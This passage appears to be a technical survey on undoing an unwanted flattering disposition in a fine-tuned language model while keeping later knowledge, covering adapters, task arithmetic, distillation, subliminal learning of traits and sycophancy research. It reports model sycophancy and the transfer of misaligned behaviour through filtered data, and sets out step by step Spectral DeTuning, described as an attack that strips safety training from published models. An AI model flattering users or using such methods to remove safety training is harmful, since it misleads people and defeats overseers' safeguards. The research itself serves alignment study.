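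When trained on ten rewordings of each of the 3,000 facts, the model learned 99% of the facts, but its MMLU score fell to 44.1%. Adding one fact the model already knew for each new one gave a higher MMLU score of 62.3%, but the model learned only 92% of the new facts. The recall test reused the training questions, so it measured whether the model could recite the facts but not whether it could use them in a task.

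The most awkward result for anyone who wants separate modules concerns refusals. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the 21,036 questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on a single fact, it declined fewer than 4%, and after ten facts it declined none. An adapter trained only on facts had therefore removed a disposition, the willingness to admit ignorance. A developer who detaches the warmth adapter in July will still have whatever changes of manner came with the knowledge adapter. (Detaching the knowledge adapter would bring the refusals back, but the facts would go with it.)

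Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, looked for the limit on how much an adapter can store. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1024 on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of either an invented phone book or false statements that contradict what the model had already learned, such as "Paris is in Italy". The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. At each rank, recall stayed high until the material reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. Higher ranks raised that limit, but with diminishing returns, and adapters stored the most per trained parameter at low ranks, around 4.

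Twenty thousand tokens is about thirty pages of text, very little compared with five months of training. Phone numbers are unusually hard to store because no number helps predict another, and a medical textbook should compress better. Still, a developer would need either high ranks or many adapters.

The format of the training material also affects how well an adapter learns it. Back and colleagues trained adapters on the introductions of 15 recent research papers and had a judge model grade answers about them from 0 to 10. Llama adapters scored 3.2 when trained on the original text, 5.9 when trained on 40 questions and answers about each paper, and 6.8 when trained on a mixture of the text, summaries, rewrites and questions.

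### Running several adapters at once

Because low-rank adapters use their parameters most efficiently, Back and colleagues split a 64,000-token phone book among eight rank-4 adapters. Together, these had as many trained parameters as a single rank-32 adapter and recalled the phone numbers much better, as long as the system always switched on the right one. For the research papers, a program had to choose the adapter by comparing the question with each paper's text, and the separate adapters did worse than a single adapter trained on all the papers.

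Using several adapters together didn't solve this. When Back and colleagues merged between one and five adapters, all relevant to the questions, scores fell with each addition. Summing three adapters at full strength was the worst method they tried, and dividing the sum by three recovered most of the loss.

This result matters for the plan to train D and K separately and run both, because adding adapters at full strength is the method that failed. However, the three adapters in that test all held the same kind of material, so their shared parts, such as the habit of answering briefly, would have been added three times. A warmth adapter and a medical adapter may have less in common. If they do clash, the developer has to choose between training K with D off, which risks a worse model while both are running, and training K with D on, which risks a worse model after D is removed.

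### Adapters that carry a person's style

Adapters trained for individual people already involve both manner and memory. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, trained one adapter per person and compared this with retrieval, in which a program searches a person's history and puts relevant passages into the prompt. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

The adapters captured style well. For 50 fiction writers, they raised the log-probability of the writer's actual next token by 0.473 on average, making the token about 1.6 times as likely. Retrieval raised it by 0.060, making the token about 1.06 times as likely. The adapters did better than retrieval for every writer.

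Facts were another matter. Deng generated conversation histories for 50 invented people and asked about things they had mentioned and things they never had, such as a peanut allergy. For the second kind, the right answer was that the subject hadn't come up:

| Method | Correct on facts in the history | Correct on facts absent from it |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with an instruction to abstain | 35.3% | 99.0% |
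| Adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with an instruction to abstain | 70.7% | 53.3% |

With the adapter, the model recalled real facts twice as often as with retrieval, but it almost always fabricated an answer when there was no fact to recall. The model without any history did about as badly on absent facts, so the adapter mostly left an existing tendency in place. An instruction to abstain fixed about half of the cases.

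Deng also tried removing only the part of each adapter attached to one type of matrix in layers 21 to 35. Correct answers about absent facts rose from 40.3% to 73.3%, but correct answers about real ones fell from 42.0% to 22.3%. That part of the adapter was helping the model both remember and confabulate, so removing it couldn't reduce confabulation without also harming recall. Developers who try to save a mixed adapter by trimming it can expect a similar problem.

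These results come from a single-author preprint, and the style advantage over retrieval disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama adapters were still weak on absent facts, getting only 3.0% of them right. This suggests putting dispositions in adapters and keeping specific facts in a searchable store of text. Facts in such a store would survive even a full rollback, because they were never in the weights. Skills such as fluent Portuguese are harder to store that way, because a program can't look them up as a passage of text.

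### An adapter for each task

Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *MLUBench*, took the modular design further, in order to make a model forget things. Their benchmark asks models that handle both pictures and text to stop answering questions about certain well-known subjects, including films, animals and companies, in four successive batches. Ordinary methods, which edit the same weights again for each batch, broke down. With gradient ascent on the LLaVA-7B model, the score for refusing questions from the first batch fell from 0.38 to 0.01 by the end, and the score for answering questions that the model should still answer fell from 0.12 to 0.01. (The maximum for each is 1.)

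Li and colleagues instead train one adapter per batch to refuse that batch's questions, and never change the base weights. A separate model, the gate, identifies the subject of each incoming question. If the subject is on a batch's list, the system attaches that batch's adapter. Otherwise the original model answers. On the first batch, the system scored 1.00 for refusing and 0.93 for answering, and neither score changed as the other three batches arrived. Since each adapter starts from the same base and works alone, adding or deleting one can't affect the rest.

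An adapter takes only about 11 minutes to train and occupies only about 170 megabytes. The system needs roughly 2 seconds to match a question and 4 to attach an adapter. The gate has to be very accurate. A smaller gate model with an average accuracy of 97.1% lowered the answering score on the second batch from 0.88 to 0.64. Without a gate, a model trained to refuse one batch after another increasingly refused questions it should have answered.

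For rollback, this is the cleanest arrangement so far, because the developer can withdraw any one adapter exactly. It also has a serious limit. The gate works because every question has an identifiable subject, but flattery can appear in a conversation about anything. A warmth adapter would have to stay on all the time, alongside whichever knowledge adapter the gate chose, and then the adapters could interfere with one another again. (The benchmark also gives full marks for a polite refusal. The base model still knows everything it has supposedly forgotten.)

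### Recovering the original weights without a backup

A developer may have merged an adapter, deleted the original model and lost the adapter file. The merged matrix W′ alone isn't enough to recover W, because many pairs of W and sBA add up to W′. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues showed that several merged models made from the same original can be enough to recover W.

Each model i has a matrix W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is its own low-rank change. The researchers look for the shared W and the separate changes that minimise

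Σ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with each Mᵢ limited to rank r

A wrong guess at W leaves differences that low-rank changes generally can't account for, and with enough models this narrows the guess down to the right one. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, works on each matrix separately:

1. Average the merged matrices to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each merged matrix, then use singular value decomposition to keep only the r strongest directions of each difference. These are the estimated adapters.
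3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its own model's matrix and average the results, which gives a better guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

The method converges better if it starts with a lower rank and raises it gradually. It doesn't require the ranks in advance, because the difference between two of the models has a rank of at most the sum of their adapters' ranks, and comparing enough pairs reveals the individual ranks.

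Five fine-tuned models were enough to recover the original weights of an image classifier, and five were enough for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using adapters from a public website. Recovering Mistral-7B took twelve models after supervised fine-tuning and eight after a further stage of training on human preferences. In the human-preference experiment, the typical squared error per weight fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ in the fine-tuned models to about 10⁻²² in the recovered one. Recovery took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

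Horwitz and colleagues presented this method as an attack because it could strip the safety training from published models, but a developer who has lost the backup could also use it to recover the original weights. It requires no training data and doesn't involve running the models, but it needs several models fine-tuned with LoRA from exactly the same weights. It doesn't work after full fine-tuning, which trains every weight directly.

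The method recovers the versions' common ancestor, which may not be the clean model. If the company merged the warmth adapter in January and then made eight specialist versions from the result, the method would reconstruct the flattering model. If it made the eight versions from the clean model and gave only one of them the warmth training, the method would recover the clean weights. The company could then subtract those weights from the warm version to recover the lost warmth adapter, and subtract that adapter from a later model.

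## Restoring the old checkpoint and teaching it again

A developer who has the clean weights, from a backup or recovered from several merged models, can update the old model instead of repairing the flattering one. The restored θ0 never had the warmth training, so flattery can return only through whatever the developer uses to teach it the material from February to June. That could be the original training data, the current model's answers, or written records that the restored model can look up.

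### Replaying the later training

Repeating the later training from θ0 gives θK by definition, as long as the data would have been the same without the warmth training. This takes as much compute as the extra run for a process sidecar. Researchers who study how to remove the influence of particular training data define this standard formally. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) calls a removal method exact if it produces models with the same distribution as models retrained without the unwanted data. Retraining is the most straightforward exact method.

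The stored data must go back as far as the unwanted change. A developer who had kept only the material from April onwards would have to start from an April checkpoint, which already has the unwanted flattery. *Form and Function* tested a less demanding version called window replay, which keeps only a recent stretch of data and trains on it again. The larger of two windows had the lowest later error of any realistic method in 40 of 108 set-ups, and it could come close to exact recovery when the unwanted data lay inside the window. One advantage of replay over subtraction is that it also rebuilds the training program's running record of recent steps.

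### Data the model helped to make

Whether a model flatters people has no effect on the textbooks and programming manuals it learns from, but it can affect much of a modern model's training data, because the model helped produce that data.

If T, the later training, now also takes the data d as an input, the target is

θK = T(θ0; d₀)

where d₀ is the data the model would have met without the warmth training. The developer has saved d_D, the data that the flattering model met, so replay gives T(θ0; d_D). The two results agree only if the disposition had no influence on the data.

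A saved log of the model's reinforcement learning is full of flattering answers, and so are its conversations with users. Deleting the flattery doesn't fully fix this, because users who wanted blunt criticism may have stopped asking for it, and their questions would then be missing from those conversations. An AI agent that chooses what to read and whom to write to would have influenced its data even more.

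The developer can repair some of this. If it kept the prompts and reward signals, it can run the reinforcement learning again and let the restored model write its own answers. It can't rerun five months of conversations with real people, but it can filter them for flattery. Filtering may miss something that isn't visible in the text, and this danger is greater when the current model acts as the teacher.

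### Distilling from the current model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher would be θDK and the student θ0. Distillation is attractive to a company that has deleted the later training data because it doesn't require them.

In off-policy distillation, the teacher answers a set of questions and the student trains on the teacher's answers, sometimes also matching the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies the probability it assigns to each of the student's words.

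Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the same base model (*On-Policy Distillation*, 2025). The copy reached its teacher's level in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for the original training, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less compute. Most of the original effort had gone into searching for good strategies, which the copy didn't have to repeat.

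New facts are harder to pass on this way. The base model could already produce roughly the right kind of mathematics, but Thinking Machines notes that a student with no knowledge of a subject starts with essentially no chance of producing the relevant words. If θ0 never writes the name of a drug approved in March, a teacher that only scores θ0's own words cannot teach it that name. The developer would first have to train θ0 on answers written by the teacher, and choose questions that bring out the new facts, because θ0 would not learn any facts missing from those answers.

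The other difficulty is that the teacher flatters people. The developer could remove every flattering answer and train the old checkpoint on the rest, but this may not be enough.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic procedure:

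1. Instruct a model to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on what remains, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal.

The copy often names cats. Cloud and colleagues also got students to inherit harmful behaviour from filtered numbers, code and written reasoning.

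They gave a mathematical explanation that depends on shared starting weights. In a simplified version, the student starts at θ0 and the teacher is at θ0 + Δ, with Δ small. On any given prompt, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying that movement by Δ shows whether it goes towards the teacher:

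Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about.

A restored checkpoint and its flattering descendant seem to fit this description, but Δ is now the sum of the flattery, τD, and the later change, which can be written κ. The result covers the sum. The movement along τD alone is proportional to

‖JτD‖² + (JτD) · (Jκ)

which is negative if the later learning pushes the outputs strongly enough in the opposite direction. The algebra therefore makes the return of flattery likely without proving it. It also covers a single small step from a nearby start, an assumption that *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines in longer training.

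### How closely the experiments match a rollback

The closest test comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to behave badly in a narrow area, such as medical advice, and used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The lessons were answers to ordinary questions on many subjects, and another model had filtered out any bad ones the teacher wrote. They counted coherent answers that were unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. The original model gave these 6.7% of the time and the teacher 83.3%. The students' rates depended on the lessons:

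| How the student learned | Ordinary questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on those answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher scoring them | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Imitating filtered answers to ordinary questions carried over about two thirds of the bad behaviour. Maths problems carried over far less of it, even though there were over six times as many of them as ordinary questions. Filtering the student's own answers during training did not change the on-policy result.

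This is a good match for January in that the teacher descends from the student's starting weights and got its disposition by fine-tuning. But the teacher had learned nothing else since, whereas θDK has had five months of further training. It's also unclear whether flattery passes between models as readily as the bad advice did.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, provide some evidence that a preference can pass from a teacher model to a student even when a long stretch of training separates them. They used small Pythia language models with checkpoints saved throughout their general training, and gave teachers from one checkpoint a preference for an animal. Students from other checkpoints, often tens of thousands of steps away, picked it up from number lists. Later checkpoints generally transmitted and acquired the preference better than early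 ones. However, the preference was the last thing the teachers learned, so these tests don't show what happens when months of other training follow it.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and they couldn't produce it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did produce it when training all the weights, and Askin's results are from Llama 3.1, using ordinary language instead of numbers. The effect also depends on the system prompt. One of Nief's student models named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, close to the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tested the restored model with a different prompt from the one used in training might miss the effect.

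Repeating the procedure doesn't quickly remove an unwanted trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in effect restored and retaught a model ten times. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same clean model, trained only on number lists written by its predecessor. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first student did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth still did in 21.1%, while the clean model never did in 300 attempts.

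### Making distillation safer

One option is to use a teacher from another model family, provided it has the knowledge the student needs to relearn. When Tang and colleagues trained students on number lists, 97% of same-model runs ended with a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one point. But using a different model gave much less protection in on-policy distillation. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them the outside teacher transmitted more of it than a teacher from the student's own line.

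A developer who has to use θDK can choose narrow lessons, since maths carried much less of the trait than general conversation. That helps with mathematics but is little use for medicine, which the model has to discuss with people. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers is another possible precaution, but the evidence on it conflicts. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes paraphrasing as destroying the signal, while Askin and colleagues cite work in which the trait survived it.

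More targeted methods act on the trait's direction in the model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing this direction when making the data prevented the trait from transferring. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) instead adds a penalty to the student's training, which suppressed the trait and preserved task performance.

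A developer that knows to look for flattery could try either, but the warmth training may have instilled other habits that nobody has noticed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method for identifying a transferred trait that isn't known in advance. A student can also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found with favourite colours. A restored model might avoid praising bad essays but still give way in every argument.

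The developer can also reverse the roles and use the clean θ0 to teach the current model. Thinking Machines did this to restore a good disposition, instruction-following. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. With the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts, instruction-following recovered to 83% and the knowledge score rose to 41%. Askin and colleagues also used a clean teacher to return misaligned models to near their original behaviour, with all three kinds of training.

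Distilling from θ0 into the later model is probably the better direction, because the student already has the later knowledge and the teacher doesn't flatter. By the same algebra, it should also make the student lose a little of the knowledge that θ0 lacks. The knowledge score showed no sign of this loss, but that is only one experiment.

### How well re-taught facts last

A developer who has clean written material may want to train it into θ0. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how well a model retains facts as it is taught others. They trained twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a low-rank adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

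They compared repetitive and varied training. Repetitive training repeated one statement in two formats. Varied training used 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with what people normally believe. The test questions were new, and to pass strict grading, a model had to state the conclusion needed to answer the question. For example, if a model was asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen and only recited the melting point, it would pass under lenient grading but fail under strict grading.

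After the twentieth fact, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repetitive training and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. Repetition had mainly taught the model to recite. Right after it learned a single fact by repetition, its lenient score was 26 to 28 points above its strict score, compared with 3 to 4 points after varied examples.

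Surprisingly, whether the model remembered a fact depended much more on how later facts were taught than on how that fact was taught. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either repeated or varied statements at each stage. When the later facts were taught with repeated statements, the model correctly answered 9.0% of questions about the first fact if it had also been taught with repeated statements, and 7.8% if it had been taught with varied ones. When the later facts were taught with varied statements, it answered 47.8% and 44.2%, respectively. Variety may not explain the whole benefit, because repeating one sentence changes the weights more than training for the same number of steps on different sentences.

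The researchers also tried distillation without a separate expert. The teacher was the model itself with the new fact in its prompt, and the student had to answer without seeing the fact. After twenty facts, strict accuracy on the earlier ones was:

- 13% when the student trained on answers the teacher had written beforehand (off-policy).
- 27% when the student wrote the answers and matched the teacher's probabilities, with mismatches weighted by those probabilities (on-policy, forward KL).
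- 31% when the student's own probabilities supplied the weights (on-policy, reverse KL).

All three did worse than direct training on varied examples, but they are still interesting for rollback because a copy of θ0 given a clean document can't pass on flattery that it never had. Other results on self-teaching are mixed. *MixSD* (2026) reports a better balance between learning new facts and keeping old abilities than ordinary fine-tuning or earlier self-distillation. *Denser neq Better* finds that on-policy self-distillation fails to prevent forgetting and can collapse on unfamiliar material.

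A penalty that pushed each new adapter towards being orthogonal to the earlier ones gave no clear gain. Strict accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with the penalty, 44.4% without it and 45.6% with ordinary merging. The adapters already overlapped very little, so the penalty had little to correct.

Some facts left traces after the model could no longer answer questions about them. In 54 cases from the repetitive training, the model failed every question about an earlier fact, but the log-probability it gave to a plain statement of that fact kept a median of 69% of the rise from the original lesson. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% included something from a later fact. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model had lost access to the facts without losing them entirely, although they didn't show that the facts could be recovered.

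Even varied lessons made the model worse at other tasks. After twenty facts, its average score on a mixture of maths, general knowledge and formatting tasks had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. A developer reteaching θ0 has an easier job in one respect, because all the material is available at once and can be shuffled. The developer could also mix in some of the original training data. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that a small amount of this data greatly reduces forgetting.

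### Giving the restored model written records

The developer can avoid the forgetting problem by leaving θ0's weights alone and using retrieval to put written records into its prompt.

When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant invented fact into the original model's prompt, the model answered 91% of questions correctly under lenient grading, compared with 4% without the fact. The 91% can't be compared directly with the 46% for facts trained into the weights, which comes from strict grading. A fairer comparison uses strict grading and only questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge. After the twenty varied lessons, the model got about 46% of these right from its weights and 77% with the fact back in the prompt. Before any lessons, it got 83% right on a separate set of invented facts supplied in the prompt.

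In those tests, the model received exactly the sentence it needed. A real system has to find that sentence first, and Deng's model still got most questions about real facts wrong when it used retrieval. Records also work better for facts than for skills.

Reading notes doesn't change the restored model's weights, so it can't cause subliminal learning. But the notes can still be slanted. If the flattering model wrote in April that a user's novel was almost ready for publishers, the restored model may repeat that judgement in July. Somebody can read the note and correct it, which is much easier than finding the same judgement among billions of weights. If the developer later fine-tunes the restored model on those notes, subliminal learning becomes possible.

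### Choosing a method for each kind of knowledge

| Method | Cost | Usable knowledge | How flattery could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | all the later training again, with its data | the same facts and skills as θK, if the data were independent | through data that the flattering model influenced |
| Distillation from θDK | cheap for skills that θ0 nearly has, and no later data needed | whatever the prompts bring out, with new facts the hardest | through the teacher, even if its answers look clean |
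| Written records | little at first, then a search and extra reading for every question | facts that the search finds, but few skills | through slanted records while they are in the prompt |

A developer could use different methods for different material. It could replay the textbooks and manuals, rerun the reinforcement learning with θ0 writing its own answers, and put facts from users' conversations into records that somebody has checked. It would then need to distill from the flattering model only those skills whose training data no longer exist.

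## How far knowledge and dispositions are separate in the weights

Subtraction, averaging, adapters and reteaching all depend on the assumption that a network can keep its later knowledge without the disposition. A model's behaviour can show one without the other, but the evidence that they are separate in the weights is more mixed. Training a model to be a polite assistant seems to leave its older facts in the same place in the weights, but training it not to flatter often makes it worse at accepting corrections.

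### The condition that task arithmetic needs

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what has to be true of a network for adding and subtracting task vectors to work. They called the condition *weight disentanglement*. Suppose a developer fine-tunes copies of θ0 on two tasks whose inputs don't overlap, such as reading traffic signs and naming birds, and gets the vectors τ₁ and τ₂. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. The network is weight disentangled if, over a range of strengths α₁ and α₂, the output f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) equals

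- f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁) when x is a traffic sign
- f(x; θ0 + α₂τ₂) when x is a bird
- f(x; θ0) when x is anything else.

Each vector then changes the network's answers only on its own task, and subtracting the traffic-sign vector can't affect the birds.

Real networks only come close to this. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the error as the share of traffic signs on which adding the bird vector changed the network's answer, plus the share of birds on which adding the traffic-sign vector did. In CLIP, this error was small near θ0 and grew once the vectors' strengths rose above 1.

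The property comes from general training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights instead of a trained CLIP, fine-tuning on single tasks still reached 48.5% accuracy on average, but adding the vectors together gave 5.5%, about chance. They also strengthened the property by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network, which takes somewhat more computation. When they subtracted the resulting vectors from the largest CLIP, accuracy on the target tasks fell to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary vectors. Accuracy on the control task was the same for both kinds of vector.

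The definition doesn't fit a disposition, though, because it requires inputs that don't overlap. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) restates the condition as behaviour on each task depending only on that task's vector. If a warmth vector met this condition alongside a medical one, it would have no effect on answers to medical questions, but flattery can appear in those answers. The January developer needs a weaker condition, in which the medical training determines which drug the answer names and the warmth training determines only the tone of the answer.

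A developer could check part of this with the same error count. On a multiple-choice medical exam there is nowhere for praise to appear, so any answer that changes when the warmth vector comes out is a change in what the model says about medicine. (A low count would be encouraging, but it wouldn't cover open-ended advice.)

### Behaviour laid over older knowledge

Some experiments suggest that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin layer of behaviour to abilities that stay intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on artificial tasks, so that they knew what each network could do. One network learned, among other things, to count the a's in a string of letters. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. A network can answer correctly on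 these strings by counting the a's and adding one, and the evidence suggests that this network learned to do roughly that. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the network count a's again and lowered its score on b's.

Jain and colleagues call the thin layer a wrapper. They found the same pattern in small story-writing models that they had fine-tuned to stop producing plot twists. A simple classifier could still detect information about twists in the models' internal activity.

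If warmth training adds a wrapper, a developer should be able to remove it easily and keep the knowledge. But the wrappers in these experiments were thin when fine-tuning was gentle and the model could use an old ability as a shortcut. With larger training steps and no shortcut, fine-tuning also changed the underlying computation. The models in these experiments also learned the knowledge first and the wrapper last, which makes the wrapper easier to remove, whereas the January model learned medicine after the wrapper was in place.

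Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for the same separation in full-sized models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To find where a model handles a fact, they used a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record its internal activity at every layer and word.
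2. Run it on a matching false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the activity at one layer and word with the recorded activity from the true one.
4. Measure how far the model's verdict moves from "false" towards "true".

Doing this for every layer and word produces a map of where the fact matters. The two models' maps were nearly identical, correlating at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Copying activity from the base model into the instruction-trained one almost always had the right effect, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

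Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to truth and to refusal. A truth detector built from the base model worked about as well on the instruction-trained model as one built from that model itself, with differences of less than four points. The refusal direction did change. The instruction-trained model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction only cut it to 95%. So the training changed a disposition but hardly affected the facts, and a rollback that keeps learned knowledge depends on this kind of separation.

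However, the maps are coarse. They show layers and word positions rather than individual weights, and the researchers set everything in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them. The comparison also only works for facts the base model already had. It is therefore good evidence that a new disposition can leave old knowledge in place, but it provides little evidence about knowledge learned afterwards.

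Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small Qwen model new facts by fine-tuning it on 8,000 questions it couldn't answer, along with 8,000 it could. They then tested it on other questions it had been able to answer before the training. They also tried training only some of the layers. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's information separately.

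| Layers trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Known facts left out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer in the right format but taught it almost no facts. Attention-only training also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions, raising the share of comparisons in which a judge model chose the model's answers from 38.8% to 47.2%. Training the whole model raised it to 50.5%.

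This suggests that a developer could plan ahead by training the warmth into the attention layers and the later facts into the feed-forward layers, then resetting the attention layers if the warmth goes wrong. However, Kaplan and colleagues didn't test anything like flattery, and the second row of the table shows that training only the feed-forward layers taught the model the format too. Training on the later facts would therefore probably also affect the model's manner. The two sets of layers would also have adjusted to each other during training, as a pair of adapters does.

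### Flattery and the ability to accept a correction

A model should keep its answer when a user disputes it without giving a reason, and change it when the user gives a good reason. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviors in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They asked four open models questions from four collections. If the model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

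Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given a reference note. Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies to make them keep correct answers under pressure.

For three of the models this worked on all four collections. But in nine of those twelve cases the model also became less likely to correct itself in response to at least one kind of note. The worst case was Llama-3.1 on a fact-checking collection, where the training cut caving in by 32.9 points and justified corrections by about 50. On questions about obscure people and works, by contrast, the same model caved in 41.9 points less often and corrected itself *more* often, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. (The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely gave in to begin with, and the training made it give in more.)

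Training for both goals at once helped, but in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and collection, the two abilities still did not improve together.

Ma and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. On one collection, they listed the 50 neurons that contributed most to caving in and the 50 that contributed most to justified corrections. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists. They also calculated the average shift in internal activity that each kind of message caused. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84 across all models and collections.

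Some of this overlap may come from reading a follow-up of any kind, because Ma and colleagues measured both shifts against a run with no second message. Comparing pressure with a neutral follow-up would have separated the two better. Making the directions orthogonal helped a little. Of 36 settings for steering the models as they ran, 10 increased corrections without increasing caving in, up from 5.

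Testing an edit meant to reduce flattery requires control tasks in which the user is right and the model is wrong, because a factual quiz would not show whether the edit had made the model reject valid corrections.

### Overlap makes damage worse

The last column of Kaplan and colleagues' table shows that learning new facts made a model worse at recalling old ones. A model trained only on questions it could already answer scored 95.8% on other such questions held out of training. When the training data also included new facts, it scored 78.0%. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was running out of room or particular facts were interfering with each other.

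One experiment taught a model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes. After training on a million places with realistic names, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak. With up to a million code names, it never fell by more than 4 points, so lack of capacity can't explain the larger loss. Names that were part realistic and part code fell in between. At 10,000 places, the losses for the four kinds of name were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. The loss was larger the more closely the model's internal representations of the names had resembled those of real cities before training.

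A simple model of memory accounts for the pattern. Let k be the internal representation of a place, and u the output direction that makes the model name a given country. One training step on a new place, j, changes the score of country y for an old place, h, by

η · (u_y · (u_a − ū)) · (k_j · k_h)

where η is the learning rate, a is the correct country for the new place, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current guesses. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece in proportion to how similar the model's representations of Bergadena and Milan are, and a random code is hardly similar to Milan at all.

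Flattery isn't tied to any particular subject, so on this account warmth training would change how the model responds to features that nearly all prompts share, and would therefore affect all of those prompts. This could make medical knowledge hard to preserve, because no region would be left untouched. It could also be fairly harmless, if it makes praise more likely everywhere without changing which drug the model ranks first. The equation is consistent with both outcomes, and Kaplan and colleagues tested it only on facts.

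They reduced the interference by freezing a copy of the model after brief training on the question format, then penalising later versions for giving different output probabilities from the copy's. The drop in performance on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights didn't achieve this, which is another reason to judge an edit by behaviour instead of by distance in weights. A developer retraining θDK to stop flattering could use the same penalty on factual questions, with θDK itself as the frozen copy, though subliminal learning would be a risk.

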